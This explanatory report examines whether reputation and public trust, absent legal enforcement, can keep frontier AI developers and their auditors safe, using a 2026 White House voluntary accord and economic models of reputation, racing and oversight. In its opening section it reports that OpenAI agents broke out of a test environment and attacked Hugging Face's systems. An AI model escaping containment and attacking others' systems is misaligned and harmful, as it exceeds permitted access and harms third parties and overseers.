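# Can public trust keep AI developers and regulators safe without enforcement?

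## What it means to rely on trust instead of enforcement

A handful of companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems, called frontier models. Regulators, outside auditors and the companies' own boards are responsible for checking that these systems do no serious harm. Where nobody has the legal power to punish carelessness, developers and those who check them may still behave well because they want to keep the trust that brings them customers, money and influence. In autumn 2026, the United States government chose to rely largely on this motive.

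On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page document at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The meeting followed a run of accidents. In July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction, had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*. The companies' answer was to promise four layers of control, which ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. Each company undertook to set up:

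1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways";
2. an internal team with the power to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. a partnership with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses the same controls from outside;
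4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports of the internal teams and the outside auditors and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They were already doing some of this, or had promised it before, as AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* pointed out.

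Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The sixth company is Elon Musk's, but reports disagree about which one it is. The Standard lists SpaceX, while most others list xAI. Tesla Mag's *Accord sur la superintelligence* (2026) reports that the signature block reads "XAI" and attributes the confusion to SpaceX's announcement in February 2026 that it was buying xAI. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

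The document sets no penalty for a signatory that breaks its word. Trump called it "morally binding", which Outlook India took to mean a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure. The government gained no new power to fine a company or block a model.

The signatories offered trust in place of penalties. They declared that every company should develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", and that the four layers would give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). At the White House, Huang said "Safety is how trust is earned", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the day's credo.

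Huang's line covers half of how trust could keep a company safe. The other half is that a company must lose trust if it stops being safe, which is much less certain. The four undertakings include no promise to publish what the auditors find, and their reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

### Trust, shirking and equilibrium

In this report, trust means relying on someone who could gain by letting you down, and expecting that they will not. Everyday use of the word is broader. *AI and Trust*, a 2023 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, lists what he had trusted by 10:30 one morning, including the phone that woke him, the taxi driver, the pilot and the people who made his breakfast. He merely relied on the phone, since it had nothing to gain by failing to ring. Relying on the cook required trust, because the cook could have saved money by using old eggs.

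Under this definition, the trust at issue is trust in people and organisations. Expecting a chatbot to add up correctly is relying on a product, while expecting its developer to have tested it for dangerous behaviour is trusting a company that could have skipped the tests and released it sooner. Schneier warns that people can easily confuse the two with AI, because a system that talks like a friend draws attention away from the corporation that runs it.

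In economics, shirking means skipping work while still collecting the pay or trust that the work would have earned. A garage shirks when it bills for a brake inspection without taking the wheels off. Most brakes are fine, so most customers notice nothing. An AI developer shirks if it cuts a month of safety testing and still describes the model as thoroughly tested. An auditor shirks if it signs a report after reading only the summary that the company supplied. In each case, the shirker saves time or money immediately, while any harm is uncertain and may come much later.

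Whether people shirk depends on what they expect others to do. A useful concept here is equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing their own conduct while the others keep to theirs. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain. Even without police, a driver who preferred the right would have good reason to keep left, because everyone else does. Driving on the right is an equilibrium in France for the same reason, and nothing about roads or cars determines which of the two a country adopts.

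Expectations can determine whether a bank survives. Suppose that a hundred savers each put $1,000 into a bank, which keeps $20,000 in cash and lends the other $80,000 to people buying houses. If it had to sell those loans quickly, it would get only $50,000. On an ordinary day a few savers take money out, the cash covers it, and the rest earn interest. Now suppose that a rumour spreads and all hundred arrive on the same morning. The bank can raise $70,000, so the first seventy in the queue get their money and the last thirty get nothing. Savers therefore do best to leave their money in the bank if they expect others to stay calm, but to withdraw it before the others if they expect a run. The bank has the same loans in both cases, and only the savers' beliefs differ. Each belief is a self-fulfilling expectation, meaning a belief about how others will act that leads people to make it true.

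A trust-based equilibrium is one in which the desire to keep people's trust sustains good conduct without penalties from an authority. For example, the cook at a small-town restaurant with no health inspector keeps the kitchen clean because the regulars would stop coming if people fell ill, and the regulars keep coming because the kitchen has been clean. Neither side has a reason to change. But the same town could be stuck in the opposite pattern. If everyone assumes that restaurant kitchens are filthy, people rarely eat out and pay little when they do. Keeping the kitchen clean would win back few customers, so the cook does not bother.

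Savers can keep a bank safe just by staying calm, but diners' trust keeps a restaurant's food safe only if the cook fears losing it. Regulars who would come back whatever they heard would give the cook nothing to fear. The trust therefore has to be conditional, meaning that people give it only while the known record is good. For the same reason, a rise in public confidence in AI companies would not by itself show that a trust-based equilibrium was at work. It might even weaken one, if people had become more confident because they had stopped paying attention.

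Schneier doubts that the small-town mechanism can work in a large society at all. He argues that, of the four things that lead people to act in a trustworthy way, morals and reputation work between people who know each other, while law and security technology work among strangers. A traveller eating in a strange city, for example, trusts the health code rather than a cook they have never met. He concludes that the market will not produce trustworthy AI on its own and that government must require it.

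One of Schneier's own examples complicates his argument. He writes that taxi driving used to be among the most dangerous professions, and that Uber changed this with constant surveillance and star ratings that drivers and passengers give each other. These ratings are a form of reputation that works among millions of strangers. They work because someone who was in the car rates every ride, whereas nobody outside an AI developer sits in on its safety tests. Schneier also thinks reputation has some force over companies, which he calls "precisely as immoral as the law and their reputations let them get away with". It is unclear how much reputation could restrain them without the law.

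### What the three parties want

The public wants useful AI that does it no harm, but it is a mixed group. Customers can take their business elsewhere. People who never use a company's models can still be harmed by them, but they can withdraw only goodwill and political support. Both groups find it hard to check how a developer behaves. Trump described this as a difficulty for outside checkers of any kind. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes him telling reporters that it is "very hard" to have somebody get into these models because they are so complex.

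Developers want customers, capital and a lead over their rivals. In the week of the White House meeting, Basu reported, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. These valuations depend on future business, so a developer that lost its customers' trust would lose a great deal. This is the best reason for thinking that trust might discipline developers. But developers also stand to gain these sums by getting ahead, and safe development takes money and time and loses ground to rivals. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told reporters that racing between the companies was driving unsafe decisions that harm the public, and that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the harm. The size of the valuations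 doesn't show whether the incentive to keep trust is stronger than the incentive to race, because larger valuations strengthen both.

The third party is the overseers, meaning any body that checks AI developers, whether a regulator, a government testing institute, an auditing firm or a committee of the board. Their stated purpose is to act for the public, but they also want budgets, fees and reappointment, and careful checking is slow and may annoy whoever pays for it. Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, welcomed the idea of independent auditors but told Reuters that they should report to a federal agency, not to the chief executives of the companies they audit. Trump spoke of naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" but didn't say what powers they would have. An overseer of that kind would need the public's trust as much as any developer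 does, and could neglect its duties as easily.

### Three meanings of "without enforcement"

Strictly speaking, enforcement is a penalty or order that an authority can impose on a developer or overseer against its will. Removing it can leave three quite different situations.

There may be no penalty for breaking trust. If a farmer leaves eggs and a tin for coins beside an empty lane, a passer-by who takes the eggs without paying loses nothing, so only conscience gives them a reason to pay. "Morally binding", taken literally, describes this case. Trust does not restrain anyone who lacks that conscience, because the farmer never learns who took the eggs and so cannot stop trusting them.

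In other cases the wrongdoer loses only customers or reputation, as the cook in the small town would. This is the situation in which a trust-based equilibrium could exist, and the one Outlook India's reading of the accord describes.

A promise may also be voluntary but backed by the threat of legal enforcement. A landlord who fixes the boiler the day a tenant mentions the housing inspector hasn't been forced to act, but he is responding mainly to that threat. The law can back an AI company's promise in two ways. Legislators may turn the promise into a legal duty if companies break it, a possibility the signatories acknowledged when they wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Or an existing law may apply indirectly to the broken promise, as Trump's adviser David Sacks predicted securities law would.

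The accord lies between the second and third of these situations, and where it falls depends on how seriously the companies took the threat. They had some reason to discount it. Trump vowed that same day not to "stifle" the technology, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" an earlier congressional report with legislative proposals. But Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as only a start.

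These distinctions affect how to read nearly all the evidence. A company that promises outside audits and follows through may be acting from conscience, a wish to keep its customers or fear of Congress, and outsiders cannot tell which from its conduct. Good behaviour in an industry with a regulator in the background is therefore weak evidence for what trust can do alone. Bad behaviour in such an industry is stronger evidence against relying on trust alone, because it occurred even with the threat of enforcement.

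Some places have binding AI laws. The European Union has its AI Act, and in September 2026 California enacted the first American state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The question therefore concerns cases where no such law applies or where nobody has the power to make a company obey it.

Where enforcement is missing, is wanting to keep the public's trust enough to make a developer act safely, even when cutting corners would save months and few outsiders would notice? Is it also enough to keep overseers diligent, given that the public will often learn that a developer has cut corners only if an overseer has done its job?

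## Theory: when losing trust costs more than cutting corners saves

Economists studied this question long before AI, usually by asking why a seller would supply good products to customers who can't judge their quality before buying. They compare what the seller saves by cheating with what it can expect to lose afterwards. The same comparison gives an exact condition for when safe conduct is more profitable for an AI developer than cutting corners.

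### The basic condition

Suppose a developer cares only about profit and earns b in every period, say a year, for as long as the public trusts it. Developing safely costs it c per period, including money, time and the ground it loses to rivals. A developer that cuts corners saves c, but with probability p people find out and all stop dealing with it permanently. The discount factor, δ, is between 0 and 1 and measures how much next period's money is worth today. At δ = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.

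The condition follows in four steps.

1. A safe developer keeps b − c in every period. From next period onwards, and valued today, that income is worth δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + …, which adds up to δ(b − c)/(1 − δ).
2. Shirking for one period gains the developer c.
3. Shirking also puts the future income at risk. The expected loss is p times the value in step 1.
4. Safe conduct pays if the gain is no greater than the expected loss:

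c ≤ δp(b − c)/(1 − δ)

Planning to shirk in every period leads to the same inequality, so the developer cannot avoid it by cheating more often. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) derives the simplest case, in which buyers always discover bad quality. A seller whose product is worth 1 to buyers then stays honest if δ is greater than the cost of making it properly.

The table gives the lowest detection probability that keeps a developer safe when b = 4. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

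| Safety cost c | Patient developer (δ = 0.9) | Impatient developer (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 14% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 33% |
| 2 | 11% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | impossible |

Relying on trust works best when a developer is patient and its safety costs are low. At c = 0.5, exposure would cost such a developer 63 times what it saves by shirking, so even a small chance of exposure is enough to deter it. But if safety takes half of an impatient developer's revenue, detection must be certain.

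Patience here depends on how quickly shortcuts are discovered, as well as on the developer's character. If a shortcut is usually discovered after five years instead of one, each dollar of profit lost in the first year after discovery is worth 59 cents today instead of 90.

### When only some customers leave

It is generous to assume that everyone leaves. Suppose instead that a share s of the developer's custom goes when people find out, while the remaining customers don't mind whether it is safe. The exposed developer then earns (1 − s)b and no longer bothers to pay c. Compared with a safe developer, it is worse off by sb − c per period, so the condition becomes:

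c ≤ δp(sb − c)/(1 − δ)

If sb is no larger than c, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the developer does better by shirking even if detection is certain and it is extremely patient. The threshold is s = c/b, so with b = 4 and c = 0.5, the developer has to lose more than 12.5% of its business before the loss of trust can deter shirking. With c = 2, it has to lose more than half.

The threat of losing custom is still a weak deterrent just above the threshold. If a scandal drives away a quarter of custom at c = 0.5, the patient developer stays safe only if the chance of detection is at least 11%, up from 1.6%, and the impatient developer stays safe only if detection is certain. Custom here means revenue, so a few large business clients could matter more than a million people who use a free chatbot. How much custom companies actually lose after a scandal has to be measured.

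Customers can keep sellers honest without leaving forever. Cabral considers a market in which even careful sellers sometimes make a faulty product. If buyers permanently boycotted every seller that did, no seller would survive. It is better for buyers to stop buying for a limited time, or for only some of them to leave, with the lost sales just large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Careful sellers still sometimes lose trust through bad luck, which Cabral treats as necessary to keep them honest.

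### Why a reputation has to be profitable

The developer stands to lose its margin, b − c. If competition pushes b down to c, the developer has nothing to lose, and the condition fails however closely people watch.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, modelled a market where no court enforces promises about quality and customers immediately tell each other about any cheating. If the price only equals the cost of making a good product, sellers would still do better by cheating, because it brings a quick gain and they earn nothing extra by staying in business. Customers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality. Good products therefore survive only if the price stays far enough above cost for future profits to outweigh the gain from cheating. They compare this premium to "protection money" that customers pay.

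Other firms want to earn the premium too, and would normally charge less to win customers. In this market they can't, because customers take too low a price as a sign that the seller means to cheat. Firms compete instead by spending the premium on things that become worthless if they lose their good name, such as a logo or an expensive sign, and this spending serves as collateral. Assets that a firm can resell make poor collateral. An AI developer's data centres would therefore guarantee its conduct less well than its brand, since a disgraced developer could rent the data centres to somebody else.

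Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studied the size of the premium. In the terms used above, he found that b − c must be at least rc/p, where r is the interest rate that corresponds to δ (about 11% at δ = 0.9). At that rate, the margin must be at least 11% of the safety cost if detection is certain, and about eleven times the safety cost if the chance of detection is 1%. In a 1980 working paper on the same model, Shapiro explains that the premium grows when customers are slow to notice bad quality or can't easily detect it even after buying, and he gives safety features as an example of an attribute that is hard to detect.

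Shapiro also found that a legal minimum standard makes the premium smaller. A seller who exploits its reputation can then cut quality only to the minimum, so it gains less by cheating. Enforcing a basic level of safety could therefore make it easier to maintain a higher level through trust.

Companies have a further difficulty because a chief executive who plans to retire in two years may not care what happens to the company's name in ten. Kreps (1990) offered an answer in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, described in an online summary of the chapter, *Kreps (1990)* (2010). A short-lived owner buys a firm's name, trades under it and sells it on. The name keeps its price only if the owner has not abused it, so even a departing owner has a reason to behave well. Shares could give the heads of AI companies the same reason, but only if buyers learn about an abuse before they pay.

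### What outsiders cannot see

Most skipped safety tests would have found nothing, so skipping them usually has no visible result. If one skipped round of testing in 200 led to an accident that people could trace to it, and nothing else revealed the shortcut, p would be 0.5%. That is less than a third of the value needed for even the patient developer in the table. The auditors promised in the White House accord could raise p if they do their job and their findings reach people whose business the developer would miss. Users could lower p if they stop checking after a long period without incidents.

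Careful developers also have accidents, so the threat of losing trust deters developers from cutting corners only to the extent that cutting corners makes that loss more likely. If the public blames careful and careless developers about equally, paying for safety gains a developer little. Klein and Leffler describe a similar problem when customers cannot tell which firm made a product. A bad product then reduces sales across the industry, and the firm that made it bears only part of the loss. Headlines about the dangers of "AI" in general could spread the blame for one company's carelessness in the same way.

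In the argument so far, the public trusts developers because of what they stand to lose. People may also trust a developer because they believe its leaders would never cut safety, however much they stood to gain. Cabral distinguishes expecting a company to do something from believing it to be a certain kind of company. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a company that does not deserve this second kind of belief cannot keep it forever.

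In their model, a long-lived player, such as a company, deals with a series of short-lived ones, such as its customers. The company is either a committed type, which always acts the same way, or a normal type, which does whatever is most profitable. Customers never see its actions, only signals that are sometimes misleading. After a long good record, they put a single bad signal down to chance, so one small lapse does the company almost no harm. A normal company therefore lapses from time to time. These lapses make bad signals more frequent than they would be under a committed company, and customers eventually work out which type they are dealing with.

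The theorem concerns the very long run, and a patient company can profit greatly from its reputation before customers learn the truth. Cripps and colleagues note that reputations can last if something, such as a change of leadership, keeps renewing customers' uncertainty about the company. Even after customers stop believing in its good character, the company may still behave well for fear of losing business. The result therefore does not overturn the repeated-dealing condition, but it does mean that a developer's reputation for good character is no permanent substitute for meeting that condition.

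### Races and last rounds

Part of the cost of safety is falling behind rivals, and this part grows in a race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs competing for a commercial prize, where arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning. If the labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance. With Gan's numbers, a lab that delays by a month lowers its chance to about 31.7%. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, the delay would cost the lab about $16 billion in expected winnings, not including the cost of any tests.

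Gan then calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. A racing lab demands a reduction of 8.3 percentage points in this measure, while an industry under a common rule would accept 0.25. The prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. Most of the remainder arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. These figures are illustrative and assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25%, the racing lab demands 1.7 points, still about seven times what the industry would accept under a common rule.

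One lab's restraint achieves little in this model. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring. Gan concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. However, the labs in the model neither gain nor lose from customers' opinions of them. Gan's figures therefore show how strong a temptation trust would have to overcome, but not whether it could.

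The temptation to cut corners also varies over time. Cabral uses a lending example to show that a borrower who has good reason to repay on average may still run off with the money when doing so is most tempting. Similarly, a developer might have more to lose than to gain from cutting corners in an ordinary year, but not in the month before a rival's launch.

Competition can also favour safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models businesses that build products on one provider's AI model, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it cannot charge the agencies for the full benefit of a safer model. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic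 risks, so the result supports only the claim that trust can discourage frequent, visible failures in products people pay for.

Even a profitable reputation won't keep a seller honest if everyone knows when the dealings will end. In the last period the seller has no future sales to lose, so it cheats. Customers know this and won't pay for quality. The period before it then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Klein and Leffler point out that this unravelling requires a known end date. If the end is only possible, trust can survive in a weaker form. In the example with c = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a 10% chance that each period will be the last raises the required detection probability from 1.6% to 3.4%.

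A race for a decisive lead in AI could create a last round, if the winner no longer needed anybody's trust. Suppose the winner receives a prize worth 400, or a hundred years of revenue in the example, and keeps it whatever people later find out. If shirking for one period raises a developer's chance of winning by five percentage points, the developer gains an expected 20 in addition to the 0.5 it saves, and the probability of detection needed to deter it rises to 65%. If shirking raises the chance by ten points, even certain detection does not deter it.

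Exposure also has to come early enough for others to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. As it grows, each country could advance faster in secret, leaving the other less time to react. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but under six months two years later. Voluntary cooperation can last about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Customers would face the same problem if they learned of a developer's shortcuts only after it had won.

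### Harm to others and harm that ends everything

The condition accounts for what the developer loses by shirking, but not for how much harm the shirking does. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the immediate victim was another company's platform. A developer loses customers over such an attack only if they care enough about the victim to leave, or fear being next. Otherwise, s may stay below the threshold however bad the damage is.

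Conscience and social pressure could fill some of this gap. In Dupont and Karpoff's *A theory of social capital and trust* (2025), people who break their promises face disapproval from others and their own unease, as well as any lost sales. In the condition, these added penalties reduce the net gain from shirking below the c it saves. They help most where the people who decide on safety feel personally responsible for strangers.

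The condition also applies to a disaster so large that nobody is left to withdraw their trust. Suppose that shirking can never be detected but brings a small chance of a catastrophe that ends everything, including the developer's business. The developer would lose the same future income as it would if its customers left, so the chance of catastrophe replaces p in the condition. In the example with c = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a developer that cared only about profit would accept any risk of catastrophe below 1.6% per period to save an eighth of its revenue, however many people would die.

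A developer's fear for its own future restrains it to some extent, but economists disagree about how much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a winner-takes-all race in which a catastrophe strikes winner and loser alike, and finds that the players race however large the catastrophe would be. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result for two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. In their model, disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that care only about profit can hold back without government intervention. This depends largely on whether a firm can reduce the danger by slowing down, because it gains no safety by holding back if its rival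 would cause the disaster anyway.

Firms must also be able to see each other slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, two firms that see each other's decisions at once both stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will notice and follow. If each firm learns of the other's decisions after a long enough delay, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium when each firm thinks it too likely that the other would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh use "trust" for the opposite belief, confidence that a rival is rational.

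### Why good outcomes are possible but not guaranteed

The folk theorem, a result in game theory about people who deal with each other repeatedly, gives defenders of trust a general reply to these failures. As Cabral states it, if people are patient enough, any feasible outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as they could make themselves alone can be an equilibrium. Customers can stay away for a year, pay more to developers with good records, or return once a company has put things right. Rivals can slow down for as long as the others do. The failures above show that particular arrangements break down under particular conditions, and better information or a higher premium might repair some of those arrangements.

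But the theorem also allows bad outcomes. In Cabral's model, it is an equilibrium for the seller to make poor products in every period and for buyers to offer nothing, because neither gains by changing alone. This is true even when the seller is patient and buyers would detect every fault. Meeting the repeated-dealing condition therefore makes good conduct possible, but people must also expect good conduct for it to happen. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that both racing and restraint are equilibria at middling levels of danger.

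A developer could not easily escape the bad equilibrium by behaving well on its own. It would bear the full cost of doing so but win back few customers, because the public would still assume that every developer cuts corners.

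## Theory: who makes the overseers do their job

The public will often learn of a developer's shortcuts only if an overseer looks for them. But overseers can shirk too, so somebody would have to check the overseer, and somebody else would have to check that checker.

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who will guard the guards themselves. He meant that husbands who set guards over their wives could not trust the guards either. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He argued that if every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends, and no society could enforce anything. Yet societies do enforce many of their rules fairly well, so the chain must stop somewhere.

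### Where the chain of guards ends

The chain of guards watching other guards can end with someone whose ethics rule out taking bribes, even when no one is watching. Hurwicz calls such people intervenors if they also have enough power or standing to discourage corruption in the guards below them. He thinks they exist but are rare, and that well-run societies try to choose them as judges and rulers.

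Hurwicz argues that the chain can also end among selfish people. Suppose a town's safety inspectors and their supervisors are all corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Voters suffer when inspections fail and can vote the supervisors out, so the supervisors have a reason to make the inspectors do their job. The voters need no guard above them because they are also the people the inspectors protect. In another example, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials, who were not elected, set up a sting that led to arrests. The sting advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame.

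In *The Republic of Beliefs*, the economist Kaushik Basu (2018) asks the more basic question of why any law works at all. Economists traditionally treated a fine as a price that makes an offence more expensive, so people commit it less. But a fine has no effect until somebody imposes it, and according to LSE's *The Amartya Sen Lecture 2015* (2015), Basu pointed out that this person is another player in the game. Police officers and judges have their own aims, and in ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper*, he objects to theories that treat them as robots.

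In a simple example, an inspector can fine a factory for skipping a safety check, but issuing the fine takes her a day of unpleasant work. Her chief will reward that work only if he expects the mayor to ask about inspections, and the mayor will ask only if she expects voters to care. If each of them expects the next person to care, the inspector issues fines and the factory does its checks. But with the same law and the same fine, she stays in her office and the factory ignores the law if each expects the next person not to care.

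Kaushik Basu concludes that a law works by changing what people expect of each other. He illustrates this with a game in which two players must pick the same square out of ten without communicating. If somebody paints one square red, both will probably pick it. Game theorists call the red square a focal point. A new law can be a focal point for citizens and officials, who start to follow it because they expect each other to.

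Such expectations can uphold bad rules as firmly as good ones. One of Basu's examples in ThePrint is caste in India, where people who do not believe in caste may still follow its rules for fear of being shunned. Those who shun rule-breakers may do so only because they fear being shunned themselves.

Hurwicz's view is compatible with this account. He denies that an equilibrium enforces itself, but he is objecting to analysts who leave out some of the possible moves. An auditor may have no reason to switch from one honest testing method to another, but it could also sign the report without testing anything. Conduct is stable only if no one would gain by switching to any other physically possible move, including cheating. Basu applies the same standard to the officials who are supposed to stop the cheating.

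Their arguments weaken the common objection that trust is less reliable than law, because law also depends on people whom nobody compels. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that formal enforcement fails if police won't arrest, judges won't rule, presidents won't obey court orders and voters won't remove them. But it does not follow that penalties are unnecessary for the companies being regulated. The factory in the example does its checks because of the fine, even though only expectations make the inspector impose it.

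### How a weak reputation can support a strong rule

Mountain villages in Japan faced a version of this problem in the Tokugawa era, which ended in the nineteenth century. They shared forests that supplied timber, fodder and firewood, and had detailed rules about who could harvest what and when. Reputation could not uphold these rules directly, because nobody could see who was taking wood out of season. So the villages hired mounted monitors, known as detectives, who could demand cash and sake from offenders. The village could impose heavier penalties, up to banishment.

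The detectives could have taken bribes or ignored offences, so the villagers still had to trust them. But the villagers had to watch only a few people with a clear task, instead of every household in a large forest. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi, Baumard and André, 2024) turns this idea into a mathematical model. The model nests a problem that reputation cannot solve inside one that it can.

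The model has two groups, actors and choosers. Actors stay round after round, like companies with a reputation to protect. Choosers deal with a single actor and leave, like one-time customers. In each round, an actor plays one of two games.

- In the trust game, which an actor plays with probability q, a chooser decides whether to trust the actor. Trust costs the chooser something and earns the actor r. The actor can then reciprocate at a cost of c1, which benefits the chooser, or cheat and save the cost. Choosers in the next round learn what it did with probability p1.
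- In the institution game, which the actor plays otherwise, it can pay c2 towards an institution that polices the trust games, or leave this to others. Choosers in the next round learn what it did with probability p2. Contributors get nothing back from the institution, so their only reward is a better reputation.

Reciprocating pays under a condition much like the one for repeated dealing. The actor gives up c1 now. Somebody sees this with probability p1, the actor gets another trust game with probability q, and a chooser's trust is then worth r. The expected reward is p1qr, and it comes one round later, so the actor multiplies it by its discount factor δ. Reciprocating therefore pays if:

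δ ≥ c1/(p1qr)

Lie-Panis and colleagues call the right-hand side the difficulty of cooperation. It is the least patience an actor needs to reciprocate in the best case, where choosers never trust an actor without a record. If choosers sometimes trust actors without one, a good record is worth less and actors need more patience. Since δ is always below 1, nobody reciprocates once the difficulty reaches 1.

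In the numerical example, q = 0.5, r = 2 and p1 = 0.25, so p1qr is 0.25. If reciprocating costs 0.2, the difficulty is 0.8, and fairly patient actors reciprocate. If it costs 0.3, the difficulty is 1.2, and reputation alone cannot make anybody reciprocate.

Contributing is much easier to sustain than reciprocating. If contributing lowers an actor's immediate payoff by 0.1 and others see it with probability p2 = 0.75, the actor needs a discount factor of only 0.1/(0.75 × 0.5 × 2), or about 0.13. Even an actor that values a dollar in the next round at 14 cents today would contribute. The required discount factor is a ninth of the one for reciprocating, because contributing lowers the immediate payoff by a third as much and is three times as likely to be seen.

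The institution turns these contributions into rewards for reciprocating, penalties for cheating, and monitoring. Its efficiency is the amount of incentive it produces from each unit it receives. In the main example, half goes to penalties and half to monitoring. A penalty f reduces the gain from cheating to c1 − f, while monitoring raises the chance of being seen from p1 to a higher p. The patience needed to reciprocate becomes (c1 − f)/(pq(r − f)), again in the best case.

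The table applies this formula to the case that reputation could not solve, where reciprocating costs 0.3. It assumes that every actor contributes 0.1 when its turn comes.

| Institution | Penalty for cheating | Chance of being seen | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25% | 1.20 (impossible) |
| Efficiency 1/3 | 0.017 | 31% | 0.94 |
| Efficiency 3 | 0.15 | 75% | 0.22 |

All but quite impatient actors reciprocate when the institution is efficient, but only the most patient do when it is inefficient. The institution also needs enough contributors. At efficiency 3, the patience needed rises from 0.22 to 0.47 if only half the actors contribute.

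Lie-Panis and colleagues then solved the model for populations with different levels of patience. At efficiency 3, some patient populations still cooperated when the difficulty was above 3, while an efficiency of 1/3 made little difference anywhere. Where cooperation was already easy and people were very patient, the institution left them up to 1% worse off.

Choosers also need a reason to reward contributors with trust. Because contributing takes less patience than reciprocating, some actors contribute and then cheat the choosers who trust them. If too many actors do this, choosers no longer gain by trusting a contributor. Actors then have no reason to contribute, and the institution loses its funding.

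The philosopher Thomas Simpson reaches a similar view without a model. In *Trust and the Rule of Law* (2024), he argues that other people's disapproval is enough to uphold slight demands, such as not picking one's nose in public, but that heavy demands need material penalties. In the nested model, disapproval can also support heavy demands indirectly, if it only has to keep the people who impose the penalties honest.

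### The same rules with two outcomes

Even a well-designed institution can fail if people expect it to. When Italy set up regional governments in 1970, it gave them all the same powers, rules and funding. *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* (Lie-Panis, 2026) describes how a team led by the political scientist Robert Putnam followed them for two decades. Emilia-Romagna in the north had a responsive government largely free of corruption, while Calabria in the south had a slow and inefficient one. The comparison shows that copying the rules of a good institution is not enough to make another one work well, but it cannot isolate the effect of expectations because the regions also differed in wealth and history.

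In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Aghion, Algan and colleagues show how expectations alone could produce such a split. People in their model first choose whether to be civic, which means not harming others for profit. They can then start businesses, which earn between 0 and 1. An uncivic person's business also harms the rest of society, for example through pollution, and the harm is always greater than 1. Voters decide whether new businesses need a permit. The officials who issue permits come from the same population and cannot tell who is civic, so civic officials refuse everybody. Uncivic officials sell permits for a bribe of 0.5.

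Suppose each harmful business does 1.5 of damage. If more than about 63% of people are civic, voters are better off without permits. Being civic then pays slightly better, because the model gives civic business owners a small advantage in production, so everyone becomes civic. If fewer than 63% are civic, voters want permits. Permits make bribery possible, and only uncivic people take advantage of it, so everyone becomes uncivic. Both outcomes are stable, even though the opportunities and the voting system are the same.

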